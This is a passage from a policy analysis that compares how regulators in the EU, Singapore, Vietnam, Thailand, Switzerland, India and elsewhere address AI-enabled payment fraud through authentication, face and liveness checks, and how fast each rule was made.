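Dynamic linking is the EU's best example of a rule that prescribes a property and leaves the device open. As well as tying the code to the amount and the payee, the bank must show both to the customer. Suppose Anna wants to pay her landlord €900, and malware in her browser tries to send the money to a mule account. One way of implementing the rule works like this:

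1. The malware changes the payee before the order leaves the browser. The bank receives an order for €900 to the mule account and sends those details to the app on Anna's phone.
2. The phone displays them. Anna can see that the payee is wrong, and refuses.
3. The criminal tries again, and this time the malware leaves the order alone until Anna has approved it. Her phone calculates a code from a secret key *k* that it stores, the amount, the payee, and a number *n* that the bank uses only once. Call the result *f*(*k*, 900, landlord, *n*).
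4. The malware now replaces the landlord with the mule. The bank repeats the calculation for the order it is about to carry out and gets *f*(*k*, 900, mule, *n*).
5. The two codes differ, so the bank rejects the payment.

The protection in step 5 is mathematical, but in step 2 it depends on Anna reading the screen and on the malware not controlling what her phone displays. Many banks have instead used text messages that show the amount and payee beside the code. These give the customer the same information, but criminals can intercept them.

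Now suppose the criminal clones the landlord's voice and phones Anna to say his bank details have changed. Anna types in the mule's account number herself, sees the payee she expects on her phone, and approves the payment. The phone and the bank both calculate *f*(*k*, 900, mule, *n*), the codes match, and the bank sends the money. Dynamic linking detects a difference between the payment a customer approved and the payment the bank is about to make, and here the two are the same.

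It can help in between these two cases. A fake bank employee may tell Anna to read out a code to cancel a suspicious transfer. If the message with the code shows a €900 payment to a stranger, it contradicts the caller. A plain OTP, which the Indian Directions allow, would not give her this warning.

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before sending a euro transfer. Portugal's central bank ran the check on 404 million payments in the first year, according to The Portugal Brief. Anna would probably have seen a warning, because the mule's account would not be in her landlord's name. But a criminal can explain a mismatch ("it's my wife's account") or supply the mule's real name from the start. The finance director in Singapore expected to pay a company he did not know, so a matching name would have reassured him.

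### What the Payment Services Regulation changes

The Payment Services Regulation keeps this structure. The agreed text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), retains dynamic linking almost unchanged. The EBA must again draft the technical standards, this time within a year of the regulation's entry into force, keep them technology-neutral, and review them regularly. The articles on authentication do not mention AI or deepfakes.

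The regulation requires strong authentication for risky remote actions, such as raising a spending limit, changing a password or contact details, and adding a payment card to a phone or another device. A criminal who takes over an account usually does at least one of these. The rule also covers any other remote action that might imply a risk of fraud, so listing examples is less risky than listing approved methods.

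The riskiest change is in Article 85, which will let a bank use two biometrics instead of factors from different categories if it shows its national supervisor that they are fully independent at all times and that the procedure stays highly secure. This could suit people who forget passwords. But AI makes independence hard to prove for some pairs, because one video of a customer talking provides material for a fake face and a fake voice. Two biometrics on a phone can also fail together, because someone who knows the passcode may be able to enrol their own face and fingerprint.

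The EBA has 18 months to issue guidelines on how to judge independence, and the regulation applies after 21 months. If the EBA takes the full 18 months, banks and supervisors will have three months to work with the guidelines before the regulation applies. A bank would be unwise to build a system on two biometrics before the guidelines are issued.

The rules on transaction monitoring change more. The current standards require banks to consider stolen credentials, the amount, known fraud scenarios, signs of malware, and unusual use of any device or software the bank supplied. The regulation repeats this list and extends the duty to the payee's bank, which must check a payment before releasing the money. Banks must also join arrangements for sharing data about suspected fraudsters. A customer's refund can depend on this monitoring, so the wording of these rules deserves as much attention as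 the wording on authentication.

The phrase "known fraud scenarios" is well drafted. Once banks know that criminals clone children's voices to ask parents for money, their monitoring must take account of it, without any change to the law. The list of data that banks may use is less flexible. It covers the customer's typical behaviour, account history, device and session data, and payment and payee details. It does not mention whether the customer is on a phone call while paying, which can be a strong sign that someone is coaching them. A bank might argue that this counts as session data, but it cannot be sure.

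The law firm Matheson's *PSD3 and PSR published* describes the texts as "more detailed and prescriptive" in several areas, including strong authentication. PwC Legal's *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* (2026) notes that a regulation applies directly in every member state, so national legislators can no longer add stricter requirements. This removes the differences in national rules that let payment firms base themselves in a lenient country. It also makes it harder for one country to ban a weak authentication method early, as Singapore did, and show others the results.

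### Singapore's move from codes to tokens

On 9 July 2024, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) announced that the major retail banks would stop using OTPs for login within three months, for customers who had activated a digital token. A digital token is software in the bank's app, linked to the customer's phone, that approves a login without a code. *Banks in Singapore to strengthen resilience against phishing scams* (ABS, 2024) explains that banks introduced OTPs in the 2000s to strengthen security, but scammers had since learned to obtain them, for example through convincing copies of bank websites. Phishing cost people in Singapore at least S$14.2 million in 2023.

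DBS's *Making your digibank online login more resistant to phishing scams* shows how one bank applied the change from 29 July. Customers with a token could no longer log in with a code, whether it was texted to them or generated by the token. The restriction on token codes matters as much as the one on texted codes, because a customer can read out either.

The announcement covered only login, and customers without a token could log in as before, though the banks strongly encouraged them to activate one. It did not cite a notice or a penalty. MAS seems to have made the change by agreement with the banks, which is easier in a country with a few large banks.

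Tokens create a new risk, because a criminal with stolen login details can try to set up the customer's token on another phone. Singapore had already slowed this down. In late 2021 and early 2022, criminals sent texts that appeared to come from OCBC, one of the three largest local banks, and about 790 customers lost S$13.7 million. In January 2022, MAS and the banks agreed on a delay of at least 12 hours before a new token works, and on a cooling-off period for changes to contact details. During the delay, the bank notifies the customer, who can object. In 2024 the banks also began using Singpass, the national digital identity system, to check the faces of customers setting up tokens in higher-risk cases.

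Cooling-off periods do not depend on recognising a fake, and a better voice clone does not shorten them. They fail only when the customer does not notice the alert, or when the criminal keeps control of the customer for longer than the delay. In October 2025, Singapore's major banks introduced a similar delay for payments. If an account holds at least S$50,000, they reject or hold for 24 hours transfers that would take out more than half the money within a day. Unlike a token, this can protect a customer who has approved the payment.

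MAS's September 2025 paper on deepfakes is far more specific about AI. Besides its advice on biometrics, the paper recommends ways to protect a bank's own staff, according to Linklaters. Banks could install tools on company laptops and phones that warn of manipulated audio or video in real time. They could verify who sent a message, require additional checks for high-risk transactions, and divide sensitive tasks between employees. They could also rehearse a deepfake attack as part of their incident response plans and watch social media for fakes that impersonate the bank. Dividing tasks might have prevented the payment at Fideuram, which the finance director made because the chairman told him to.

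Singapore's most detailed advice on AI is in a non-binding paper. Linklaters thinks the paper sets very high standards but notes that it leaves open how far a small firm should go. The measure that changed how customers in Singapore log in does not mention AI.

Hong Kong's supervisor had chosen a stronger form three weeks earlier. *E-Banking Security ABCD* (2025), a circular from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) to the chief executives of all banks, added "Deepfake detection" to the authority's guidance on online banking with immediate effect. The annex, *Good Practices for Countering Deepfake Attacks* (2025), tells banks to review which practices are relevant to them and act accordingly. Under these practices, a bank's app should take images directly from the phone's camera, so that nobody can feed in a prepared video, and should ask customers to make varied, randomly chosen movements.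 The circular names methods as examples of how to reach a goal, and a bank can adopt something better.

### Face checks above a set amount in Vietnam and Thailand

Thailand and Vietnam specify which authentication method banks must use. In March 2023, the Bank of Thailand, the central bank, told banks to scan the customer's face for mobile transfers of 50,000 baht (roughly US$1,500) or more, and again when the day's transfers reach 200,000 baht. The check also applies when a customer raises their daily limit to 50,000 baht or more. Banks had until the middle of that year to comply.

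The State Bank of Vietnam set much lower thresholds in Decision 2345 of December 2023. Since 1 July 2024, individuals have needed a biometric match for an online transfer above VND 10 million (roughly US$380), for further transfers once the day's total passes VND 20 million, and before they first use a banking app on a new phone. The bank compares the customer's face with the chip data in their police-issued identity card, the national electronic identity system, or its own verified record. Since January 2025, customers who have not completed this matching have been unable to make electronic payments from their accounts.

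The image a face is checked against matters more than the decision to use faces, because a phone thief cannot change the photograph in a police database. A circular in force since January 2025 also requires the matching software to detect presentation attacks, so the Vietnamese rule specifies both face matching and a defence against attempts to fool it.

Criminals who know the threshold can work out how much they can take without a face scan. Someone who controls a Vietnamese customer's phone and password can send two transfers of exactly VND 10 million in a day, but no more. In Thailand, the same thief could take almost 200,000 baht, or about US$6,000, in four transfers of just under 50,000 baht. Vietnam's limits therefore let a thief take about an eighth as much, but they require far more honest customers to scan their faces.

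The rule also makes mule accounts harder to use. People who sell their accounts to criminals normally hand over the login details and do nothing more. With face checks, the criminals need the seller's face for every large transfer. But a willing seller can record the necessary videos, and only good liveness detection can tell a recording from the live person.

Like dynamic linking, a face check does nothing for Anna, because she would pass it.

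Criminals adapted to the Thai rule within months. In February 2024, the security company Group-IB described malware that posed as government apps, including one for pensions, and persuaded people in Thailand to photograph their identity documents and record a video of their face. Group-IB linked the campaign to the central bank's new requirement and concluded that the criminals made deepfakes from the recordings to get into victims' accounts. The Thai police confirmed that criminals were using captured face scans on their own phones to pass banks' checks. Instead of breaking any bank's face recognition, the malware collected the face data that every Thai bank now asked for, which victims cannot replace.

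Vietnam's presentation-attack requirement shows that a named defence can become outdated too. According to Crowe, the fraudsters in the 2024 Indonesian loan fraud used virtual camera software to feed AI-generated photos to the bank's system as if they were live. Software that only looks for a photo or mask in front of a real camera could miss this. A rule that required banks to detect false images, however they arrived, would cover both methods.

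### Which wording lasts

The argument for principles is that nobody can predict every new kind of attack. A duty to keep the probability of accepting the wrong person very low covered voice clones before most supervisors had heard of them, and it will cover whatever replaces them. Banks also know their own systems and customers better than a rule-maker does, and under principles they can adopt better methods without a change in the law.

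A rule that doesn't name the technology works only if somebody measures the result. A supervisor that asks for robust authentication but never tests it will probably get what India got, the cheapest method that every bank could defend. Smaller banks may also be unable to apply a principle. A rural cooperative bank has no laboratory to compare liveness products, so a specific instruction would serve it better.

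The main argument for naming methods is that criminals look for the weakest bank, so protection depends on the lowest standard in the market. A rule that names a method raises that standard for every bank on a known date. Compliance is also easy to see, because anyone in Vietnam with a banking app can check whether it asks for a face scan above VND 10 million, whereas customers cannot check a European bank's false acceptance rate.

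A rule that names a technology can become outdated and leave every bank relying on the same check. Criminals can then spend more on defeating that check, because one successful technique works across the market. As with the Philippine refund rule, a bank that complies may also see no reason to do more. These problems matter less if the supervisor revises the rule quickly.

Rules that name a technology go out of date at different rates. Singapore's rule removes a named method, which should last because a code that a customer can read to a criminal will not become safe again. The EU's dynamic linking requirement has lasted since 2019 because it specifies what a code must do. Rules that approve a method are the most fragile, because the approval becomes wrong once attacks improve, and a bank can go on citing it, as a Philippine bank could with voice recognition.

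## Whether supervisors act faster than AI legislators

A bank can rely on an outdated list of approved authentication methods until someone changes it. Supporters of financial supervisors expect supervisors to do so sooner than a legislature would, because a central bank can amend a circular without a parliamentary vote. Two measures help test this: the number of months from a rule's first official proposal to the day firms must comply, and the number of months between its revisions.

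For the first measure, the count in the table below starts when an authority first publishes a plan or a draft. If legislators added a duty to a bill later, the count starts when they added it. The count ends on the legal starting date, even if enforcement came later.

### From proposal to binding rule

| Rule | Made by | First proposed | Adopted | Binds from | Months from proposal to binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
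| Switzerland, liveness checks | Supervisor | October 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 | Under 1 |
| India, labels on synthetic content | Ministry | October 2025 | February 2026 | February 2026 | 4 |
| EU AI Act, ban on "nudification" systems | Legislators | March 2026 | June 2026 | December 2026 | 9 |
| Philippines, Circular 1213 | Central bank | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 17 |
| India, cross-border card payments | Central bank | February 2025 | September 2025 | October 2026 | 20 |
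| UK, refunds for scam victims | Supervisor | September 2022 | December 2023 | October 2024 | 24 |
| India, two-factor authentication | Central bank | February 2024 | September 2025 | April 2026 | 26 |
| EU AI Act, first bans | Legislators | April 2021 | June 2024 | February 2025 | 45 |
| EU AI Act, deepfake labels | Legislators | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2026 | 63 |
| EU, Payment Services Regulation | Legislators | June 2023 | Expected December 2026 | October 2028 at the earliest | About 64 |
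| EU, strong customer authentication | Legislators, then the European Banking Authority and the Commission | July 2013 | November 2015 (directive), November 2017 (standards) | September 2019 | 74 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Legislators | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 79 |

Who made a rule predicts its speed much better than what the rule is about. Payment rules and AI rules are both among the fastest and the slowest in the table. Supervisors, central banks and one ministry took at most 26 months. EU legislators took at least 45 months for everything except the nudification ban, and their payment law has been no faster than their AI law. The AI Act's deepfake labelling rules took 63 months, and the Payment Services Regulation will take about 64.

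India's information technology ministry took four months to introduce its labelling rules, which apply across industries, while the Reserve Bank of India took more than two years to introduce its authentication rules, which apply to one industry. Neither needed a vote in parliament, because both used powers from older statutes. Part of the gap arose because the ministry gave companies only ten days between publishing the final text and enforcing it, but the central bank also spent far longer on drafting.

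Some of these figures depend on where the count starts. The Reserve Bank of India announced its plan in a policy statement in February 2024. It did not publish a draft until 31 July that year, according to its press release *RBI issues Directions on Framework on Authentication Mechanisms for Digital Payment Transactions* (2025). Counting from the draft gives 20 months. The press release also notes that the framework does not call for an end to OTPs sent by text, which means many banks could keep the method they already used.

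The Swiss figure is the least reliable. The supervisor, FINMA, revised its circular on video and online identification in October 2026. Since early November, institutions have had to check that a new customer on camera is a living person. Inside IT's *Banken müssen Lebendigkeit bei Online-Anmeldung prüfen* (2026) reports that FINMA added the check in response to a consultation. The duty therefore took effect within a month of its announcement, but work on the revision had begun earlier.

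Total time also combines the time an authority takes to write a rule with the time it gives firms to prepare. The Philippine central bank, the BSP, wrote Circular 1213 in about four months. Ta-Asan reported the draft in *BSP proposes new IT risk management rules* on 29 January 2025, and the final text is dated 30 May. Banks then had about thirteen months to comply. Allowing a year for new software does not make a supervisor slow, and the same applies to the AI Act's long lead times. On writing time alone, the gap between the BSP and the AI Act is wider, at four months against 38.

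### Why EU payment law is slow

The Commission proposed the Payment Services Regulation on 28 June 2023. According to the Council of the European Union, Parliament adopted its report in April 2024, and its economic committee had to confirm the negotiating mandate after the European elections. Member states did not agree on a position until June 2025, two years after the proposal. The institutions then negotiated over who pays for fraud from 9 July to 26 November, which was less than five months.

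More than a year has passed since then, although hardly anyone in either institution opposed the deal. Member states' ambassadors approved it on 22 April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). Parliament's economic committee backed the regulation on 5 May by 50 votes to 2 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). Its chair then promised to recommend the text without amendment if the Council sent it over unchanged (Mondaq, *EU legislative drafting status of PSD3 and PSR*, 2026). The Council did not adopt its formal position until 29 October.

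Parliament has not yet voted. If it approves the text on 14 December as planned, and the text is published before the new year, the regulation will enter into force in January 2027 and apply from October 2028. Article 50, on checking a payee's name against the account number, and Article 57, on a bank's liability for getting that check wrong, will apply six months later, in spring 2029. Banks in the euro area must already make such checks under a separate law on instant payments.

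Strong customer authentication took even longer, because the duty could not apply until the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the Commission had finished the technical standards. It took 89 months from the original proposal, including the extra time supervisors allowed for online card payments. Britain, which had left the EU by then, waited until March 2022.

The EBA had once introduced much the same duty far faster. In October 2014 it consulted on guidelines for the security of internet payments, which included strong customer authentication, and it asked national supervisors to apply them from August 2015, about nine months later. But a national supervisor could decline to follow the guidelines if it explained why, and Britain's did, preferring to wait for the directive. The guidelines therefore applied in only some countries, while the slower directive applied in all of them.

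This is fairly strong evidence that the type of instrument matters more than the industry. But it comes from a handful of rules, and most of the slow ones are from the EU, where laws like these need approval from both the parliament and a qualified majority of the 27 governments. A small country with one legislative chamber might pass a general AI statute in a year.

### The Digital Omnibus and the nudification ban

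The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in 2026, is the strongest evidence that AI legislators are not always slow. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, the Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, about eight months after the proposal.

Its main purpose was to delay the duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies were still waiting for the technical standards that would set out how to comply. According to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, the Commission wanted to tie the new dates to the availability of those standards, subject to a final deadline, but the Council preferred fixed dates. The final law followed the Council's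 approach.

The postponement has little effect on payment fraud, since the high-risk list leaves out most of the software that banks use against it, though it gives banks more time before the duties for emotion recognition apply. However, legislators shortened the six months that the Commission had proposed giving older generative systems to start marking their output, so that duty began on 2 December 2026.

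EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, says that legislators treated the AI part of the package with "utmost priority" because the original high-risk deadline of 2 August was approaching. The Commission's wider proposal on data, privacy and cybersecurity had no such deadline, and DLA Piper (2026) noted in the summer that it was still going through the legislative process while the AI part had finished. The same institutions therefore handled two parts of one reform at very different speeds, more because of the deadline than the procedure.

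The Commission's proposal did not include the ban on nudification systems, which produce intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Council added it on 13 March, and it took effect on 2 December, less than nine months later. Even counting from the Commission's proposal, the ban took about a year, less time than the Philippine circular. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

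The AI Act still does not require anyone to check that a speaker has agreed to have their voice cloned. In 2026, legislators amending the Act wrote a consent rule for intimate images in a few months, and they could have added one for voices to the same bill. A lack of political interest explains the gap better than the length of the legislative procedure, although a voice rule would also have been harder to draft.

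### How often the rules change

Supervisors do better on the second measure. India's 2025 Directions replaced eight circulars, the oldest from February 2009, or roughly one change every 25 months. Some of those changes relaxed the rules, for example for small contactless payments, so not all of them were responses to fraud. The BSP amended the section of its banking manual that contains Circular 1213 within about a year. FINMA first issued its identification circular in 2016 and has revised it several times.

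The EU's technical standards on authentication have changed much less. The Commission adopted them in 2017 and amended them in 2022, mainly to extend the time between full checks from 90 to 180 days for customers who view their accounts through another company's app. The amendment helped the companies that run these apps but did not address AI.

The Payment Services Regulation may be slower still. Under Article 108 of the text agreed with the Council of the European Union, the Commission must report on how well the fraud rules work, but only seven years after the regulation enters into force, in early 2034. That report covers the refund for bank impersonation, so a formal review of whether to extend the refund to scams that clone a relative or impersonate a police officer could be more than seven years away. The reports on telecoms companies and online platforms are due after five years.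 The Commission can propose changes earlier, and the EBA must keep the technical standards under regular review.

Individual countries can act sooner on some points. Article 107 lets member states, and banks themselves, offer better refunds for certain authorised transfers and go further than the regulation on monitoring payments and warning customers. A government could therefore require its banks to refund parents deceived by a cloned voice without waiting for the EU to change its rules. This freedom does not cover the authentication rules.

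Legislators amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force, about as quickly as India's central bank revises its rules on average. The Commission must also review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and it can amend the high-risk list without a new act of Parliament and Council. It could potentially add identity verification this way, but it would have to show a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights comparable to that of the uses already listed, and financial losses from fraud may not meet that test.

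Both measures leave out the time an authority takes to notice a problem. Joseph Cox got into his own bank account with a cloned voice in February 2023, so supervisors could have known from then on that cheap AI tools threatened biometric checks. Hong Kong's guidance on deepfakes came about two and a half years later. The EU's marking duty began to apply after three and a half years, and FINMA's liveness duty a few months after that. The BSP has still not removed voice recognition from its examples of strong authentication. Counted from February 2023, the supervisors' lead shrinks, because much of the delay came before anybody proposed anything.

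### Quick rules that rest on older ones

Amending a rule is easier than writing the first one. By 2024, Indian banks had been adding a second check to online card payments for fifteen years, so the new Directions mostly reorganised and widened a duty they already knew how to meet. Circular 1213 amended existing manuals and drew much of its force from a statute Congress had passed the year before. FINMA's revision explains how institutions should meet identification duties already in Swiss anti-money-laundering law.

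The AI Act had no such base, so its drafters had to define an AI system, decide which uses were risky, and create new authorities to supervise companies that had never had a supervisor. Comparing it with a circular that adds one check to an account-opening procedure makes legislators look slower than they are. The nudification ban and Circular 1213 were both amendments, and the ban took nine months while the circular took 17.

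Legislators compare less favourably with supervisors when only first rules are considered. India's central bank issued its original card circular in February 2009 and required banks to comply by that August. The EU's first binding equivalent took more than six years. Britain's refund rules, which had hardly any precedent, took two years from the first detailed proposal, even though the regulator needed Parliament to remove a legal obstacle.

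The Reserve Bank could act quickly in 2009 only because a 2007 statute had already given it power over payment systems. Measuring a supervisor's speed from its first proposal leaves out the years a legislature spent creating that power. The real advantage of sectoral regulation may be that legislatures have finished this work for banking and barely begun it for AI. If so, the advantage will shrink as the new AI authorities gain experience and powers.

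### Fast documents that bind nobody

Supervisors' quickest responses to deepfakes were mostly guidance, such as the Singapore paper and the Hong Kong circular, which leave much of the choice to banks. Binding rules can stall, as the BSP's draft on server-side biometrics did.

That draft, which would require deepfake detection, was released in early March 2026 and still seems to be unfinished nine months later. Over almost exactly the same period, EU legislators drafted the nudification ban, adopted it and brought it into force.

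However, a binding date does not guarantee results. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) dates the ban from 2 December. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day later. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the sites' continued availability suggests that operators outside the banking system feel little need to prepare for a deadline, whereas a bank that ignored one would risk its licence.

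Supervisors can also get results without a binding rule, as Singapore's did with OTPs. DBS, the country's largest bank, changed its login within three weeks of the announcement. Customers noticed a difference sooner than under any binding payment rule in the table except the Swiss one. The approach worked because a few large banks had agreed to it in advance and all answer to the same supervisor. A request to hundreds of software companies in dozens of countries would probably achieve much less.

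### Adaptability and scrutiny

Gary Marchant, an American law professor, popularised the term "pacing problem" for the gap between technology and the law in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He thought regulators and courts were slowing down as well as legislatures, which fits the Indian central bank's 26 months in 2024–26, compared with six in 2009.

In *Regulating Machine Learning* (2023), Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the case for existing regulators. He argues that machine learning has too many uses for a single rule to suit them all, and that regulators will need to stay agile and vigilant as those uses change. In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer favour technology-neutral law where possible, partly because a rule about a particular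 technology can be out of date by the time it applies.

The AI Act illustrates the worry that technology outpaces legislation, but it also shows that a slow procedure can help. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules on general-purpose models and no duty to mark AI-generated output. Because the bill was still under negotiation when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had time to add both. A quicker procedure would have produced a law in 2022 that missed the technology behind most of today's cloned voices and scripted scams.

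Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, doubts that speed is the right measure. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she separates several problems that people describe as law "falling behind". A new technology may call for a new rule, make it unclear how an old one applies, leave it covering too much or too little, or make it obsolete. Most AI-enabled payment fraud raises only some of these problems. Stealing with a cloned voice is plainly theft, and a duty to keep false acceptances rare plainly covers fake faces. Rules that approve voice recognition are the clear case of obsolescence, and revising them quickly would help.

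Critics of quick rules think speed reduces scrutiny. Roberta Romano of Yale Law School argued in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) that financial legislation written in a hurry after a crisis tends to rest on poor information and be hard to repeal. She was writing about statutes, but a supervisor's rule can receive even less scrutiny. The public had about two weeks to comment on the draft of Circular 1213, which proposed monitoring by every bank and at the clearing house that passes payments between them. The final version contained the voice recognition example. A longer consultation might not have caught the problem, but it would have given people who work on synthetic speech a better chance to object.

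The Swiss case suggests that scrutiny can add safeguards, since FINMA introduced the liveness check in response to consultation. Haste has drawbacks in general AI legislation too. The Commission had not proposed the nudification ban, so it could not have weighed the ban's effects in its analysis of the amendment.

Consultation does not necessarily slow an agency down much. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), Jason and Susan Webb Yackee found little support for the common belief that procedural requirements have paralysed American federal rulemaking. In some conditions, federal agencies under more procedural constraints finished sooner. Central banks elsewhere work differently, but the finding weakens the claim that a supervisor has to choose between speed and care.

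Romano's remedy was to make financial laws expire unless legislators renew them after a review. John Coffee of Columbia Law School objected in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that reform is possible only briefly after a crisis, so an expiry date would let the industry undo it once the public had lost interest. His objection does not apply to expiring permission to use a method. If Circular 1213 had approved each example of strong authentication for two years at a time, banks that wanted to keep using voice recognition would have had to persuade the BSP that it still worked.

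## Whether face, voice and liveness checks can stop synthetic identities

A supervisor that approved authentication methods for two years at a time would need to know how often each method fails. Banks need the same information when they open accounts remotely. Few supervisors ask for it, and public tests provide only part of it.

Even a perfect liveness check establishes only that a living person is in front of the camera, not what that person is called or whether anyone of that name exists. The table does not account for errors in either check.

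| Application | Liveness check | Comparison of name and face with a state record |
|---|---|---|
| Invented person, AI-generated face | Stops it | Stops it |
| Invented person, fraudster's own face | Lets it through | Stops it |
| Stolen identity, fake of the victim's face | Stops it | Lets it through |
| Stolen identity, fraudster's own face | Lets it through | Stops it |
| Real person who later hands the account to criminals | Lets it through | Lets it through |

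A liveness check can detect a synthetic identity only if the criminal uses an artificial face. A criminal who appears on camera under an invented name is a living person, so the software would correctly accept them as one. The check still has some deterrent value, because some criminals will not want to leave the police a picture of themselves.

Voice checks help even less at this stage, because a bank with no earlier recording of the applicant has nothing to compare the voice with. They can help only once the account exists.

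### Rules for opening accounts remotely

The newest rule is the Swiss requirement for liveness checks of November 2026. Inside IT reports that the same revision lets institutions accept the e-ID, the state's electronic identity.

The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had proposed much the same duty in February 2018, when its draft circular required liveness detection for checking photographs (FINMA, 2018). Respondents objected, and MME's *Partial Revision of the FINMA Circular 2016/7* (2018) explains that FINMA dropped the "selfie with liveness detection" and let each institution decide how to make sure that the applicant was present. In 2021 FINMA decided that automated video checks, even with staff reviewing them afterwards, were not secure enough alone and needed an extra safeguard, such as a bank transfer or a scan of the identity document's chip (FINMA, 2021). FINMA recognised the risk early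 but chose a technology-neutral rule, and returned to liveness detection more than eight years later.

Between the 2025 consultation and the final text, FINMA also published guidance on digital fraud, based on a survey of 19 banks (FINMA (2026)). According to the law firm CMS, FINMA expects institutions to use technical means to identify deepfakes and manipulated videos, and only around half of the banks surveyed regularly included fraud indicators in reports to their executive committees. Hau (2026), in *Digital fraud at Swiss banks*, found no clear sign in the guidance that fraud is more frequent when accounts are opened online, although money-laundering reports about such accounts are rising. Hau runs a company that sells identity verification.

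FINMA's *Video and online identification* (2016) is a circular, which is somewhere between a rule and advice. FINMA issued it under its power to explain how it applies the law, not its separate power to issue ordinances. A bank could in theory use another method and argue that it satisfies anti-money-laundering law just as well. But few banks would want to argue this with the authority that licenses them, so the circular is binding in practice.

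Under the Reserve Bank of India's binding know-your-customer directions, a bank may treat a live video call as equal to a meeting in person if a trained official runs the call, varies the questions so that a recording would not fit them, and confirms that the applicant is in India. The software must include face matching and liveness or spoof detection, and the account opens only after an audit of the session. Banks must also have the system's security audited and tested with simulated break-ins, but these tests do not measure how many fake faces the system accepts.

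In June 2026 India's Home Ministry warned that deepfakes might get past facial authentication, liveness checks and video identification. IANS's *AI Deepfakes Threaten Financial Systems* (2026) reports that the ministry's advisory recommended that customer sign-up systems, including those of fintech firms, be able to detect deepfakes. The advisory creates no duty, and it stated that its warnings did not imply that any particular organisation's system was vulnerable.

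The EU's main text is the EBA's 2022 guidelines on remote onboarding, which have applied since October 2023. When no employee takes part, they call for liveness detection, pictures taken during the session, and reliable software to match the face with the document. Where the risk warrants it, the bank should add another control, such as a first payment from an account the customer already holds elsewhere. The bank should also test the system for impersonation risk before introducing it, but may do the testing itself. National supervisors must comply with the guidelines or explain why they do not.

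Mexico's amendments of 1 July 2026 add facial biometrics to fingerprints for in-person banking transactions, not remote onboarding, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards. Banks had 90 days to introduce liveness checks, and may not sell or share the biometric data. The customer's face must reach at least a 90 per cent match with government records. If that means a similarity score, it is a weak safeguard on its own, because each vendor's software has its own scale and a score of 90 on one product may correspond to 70 on another. *Mexico's new banking rules signal a new era for biometric identity verification* (Aragon, 2026) presents the change as a response to AI-driven fraud, but in a branch an employee can also look at the customer.

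American banks must form a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity, but the rule lets them choose how. In November 2024 the Treasury's financial-crime unit, FinCEN, published an alert that listed warning signs of deepfakes but imposed no new duty. The 2025 revision of the Digital Identity Guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for defences against both presentation and injection attacks, and for independent testing of biometric software. The guidelines are written for federal agencies and are voluntary for banks.

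Since 2019, Hong Kong's supervisor, the HKMA, has expected remote checks to be at least as robust as in-person ones. Its 2025 guidance on deepfakes adds good practices that each bank must consider.

| Place | Does it bind banks? | Liveness check | Independent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, revised circular | In practice | Required for online opening | None reported |
| India, video identification | Yes | Required, with an employee on the call | Of security, not of fakes accepted |
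| EU, EBA guidelines | Comply or explain | Expected if no employee takes part | The bank may test its own system |
| Mexico, 2026 amendments | Yes | Required for in-person transactions | None reported |
| US, NIST guidelines | No, only federal agencies | Required | Required for biometric software |
| Hong Kong, HKMA guidance | Expected, with a choice of method | Recommended | None specific to deepfakes |

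Only one of the texts compared here clearly calls for outside testing of the biometrics, and it does not bind banks. A Swiss or Indian bank can therefore use a liveness check that works badly and still meet its duty to have one, at least until the supervisor examines it.

### How laboratories test a liveness check

A passive liveness check requires no action from the customer. The software analyses the picture for texture, depth or lighting that would be odd in a living face. An active check requires an action, such as blinking or turning the head, and tests whether the response fits the request. Passive checks are quicker and don't reveal to an attacker what the software examines. Active checks make an old photograph useless and work better if the request is unpredictable, but the Indian advisory warns that criminals persuade people to make these movements on video calls and in fake job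 interviews.

Whichever type it is, the software can make two mistakes. It can accept a fake as a living person, or reject a living person as a fake. The international standard for testing, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines a rate for each:

- The **share of attacks accepted** is *A*/*N*, where testers make *N* attempts with one type of fake and the software accepts *A* of them. The standard calls this the attack presentation classification error rate.
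- The **share of genuine users rejected** is *R*/*G*, where *G* genuine attempts lead to *R* rejections. The standard calls this the bona fide presentation classification error rate.

Testers calculate the success rate of each type of fake separately, since an average would hide a weakness. Suppose all 300 attempts with printed photographs fail, but 30 of 300 attempts with masks succeed. The average success rate is 5 per cent, but a criminal who learns that masks work would succeed 10 per cent of the time.

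The software scores each session, and the vendor or bank sets the threshold for accepting it. A stricter threshold accepts fewer fakes but rejects more real customers. A vendor who quotes only one of these two error rates gives little information, because software that rejected everyone would never accept a fake.

The number of attempts also matters. If testers make *n* attempts and none succeeds, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at the usual 95 per cent confidence), so 300 failed attempts rule out only rates much above 1 per cent. This bound applies only to the types of fake that the testers tried.

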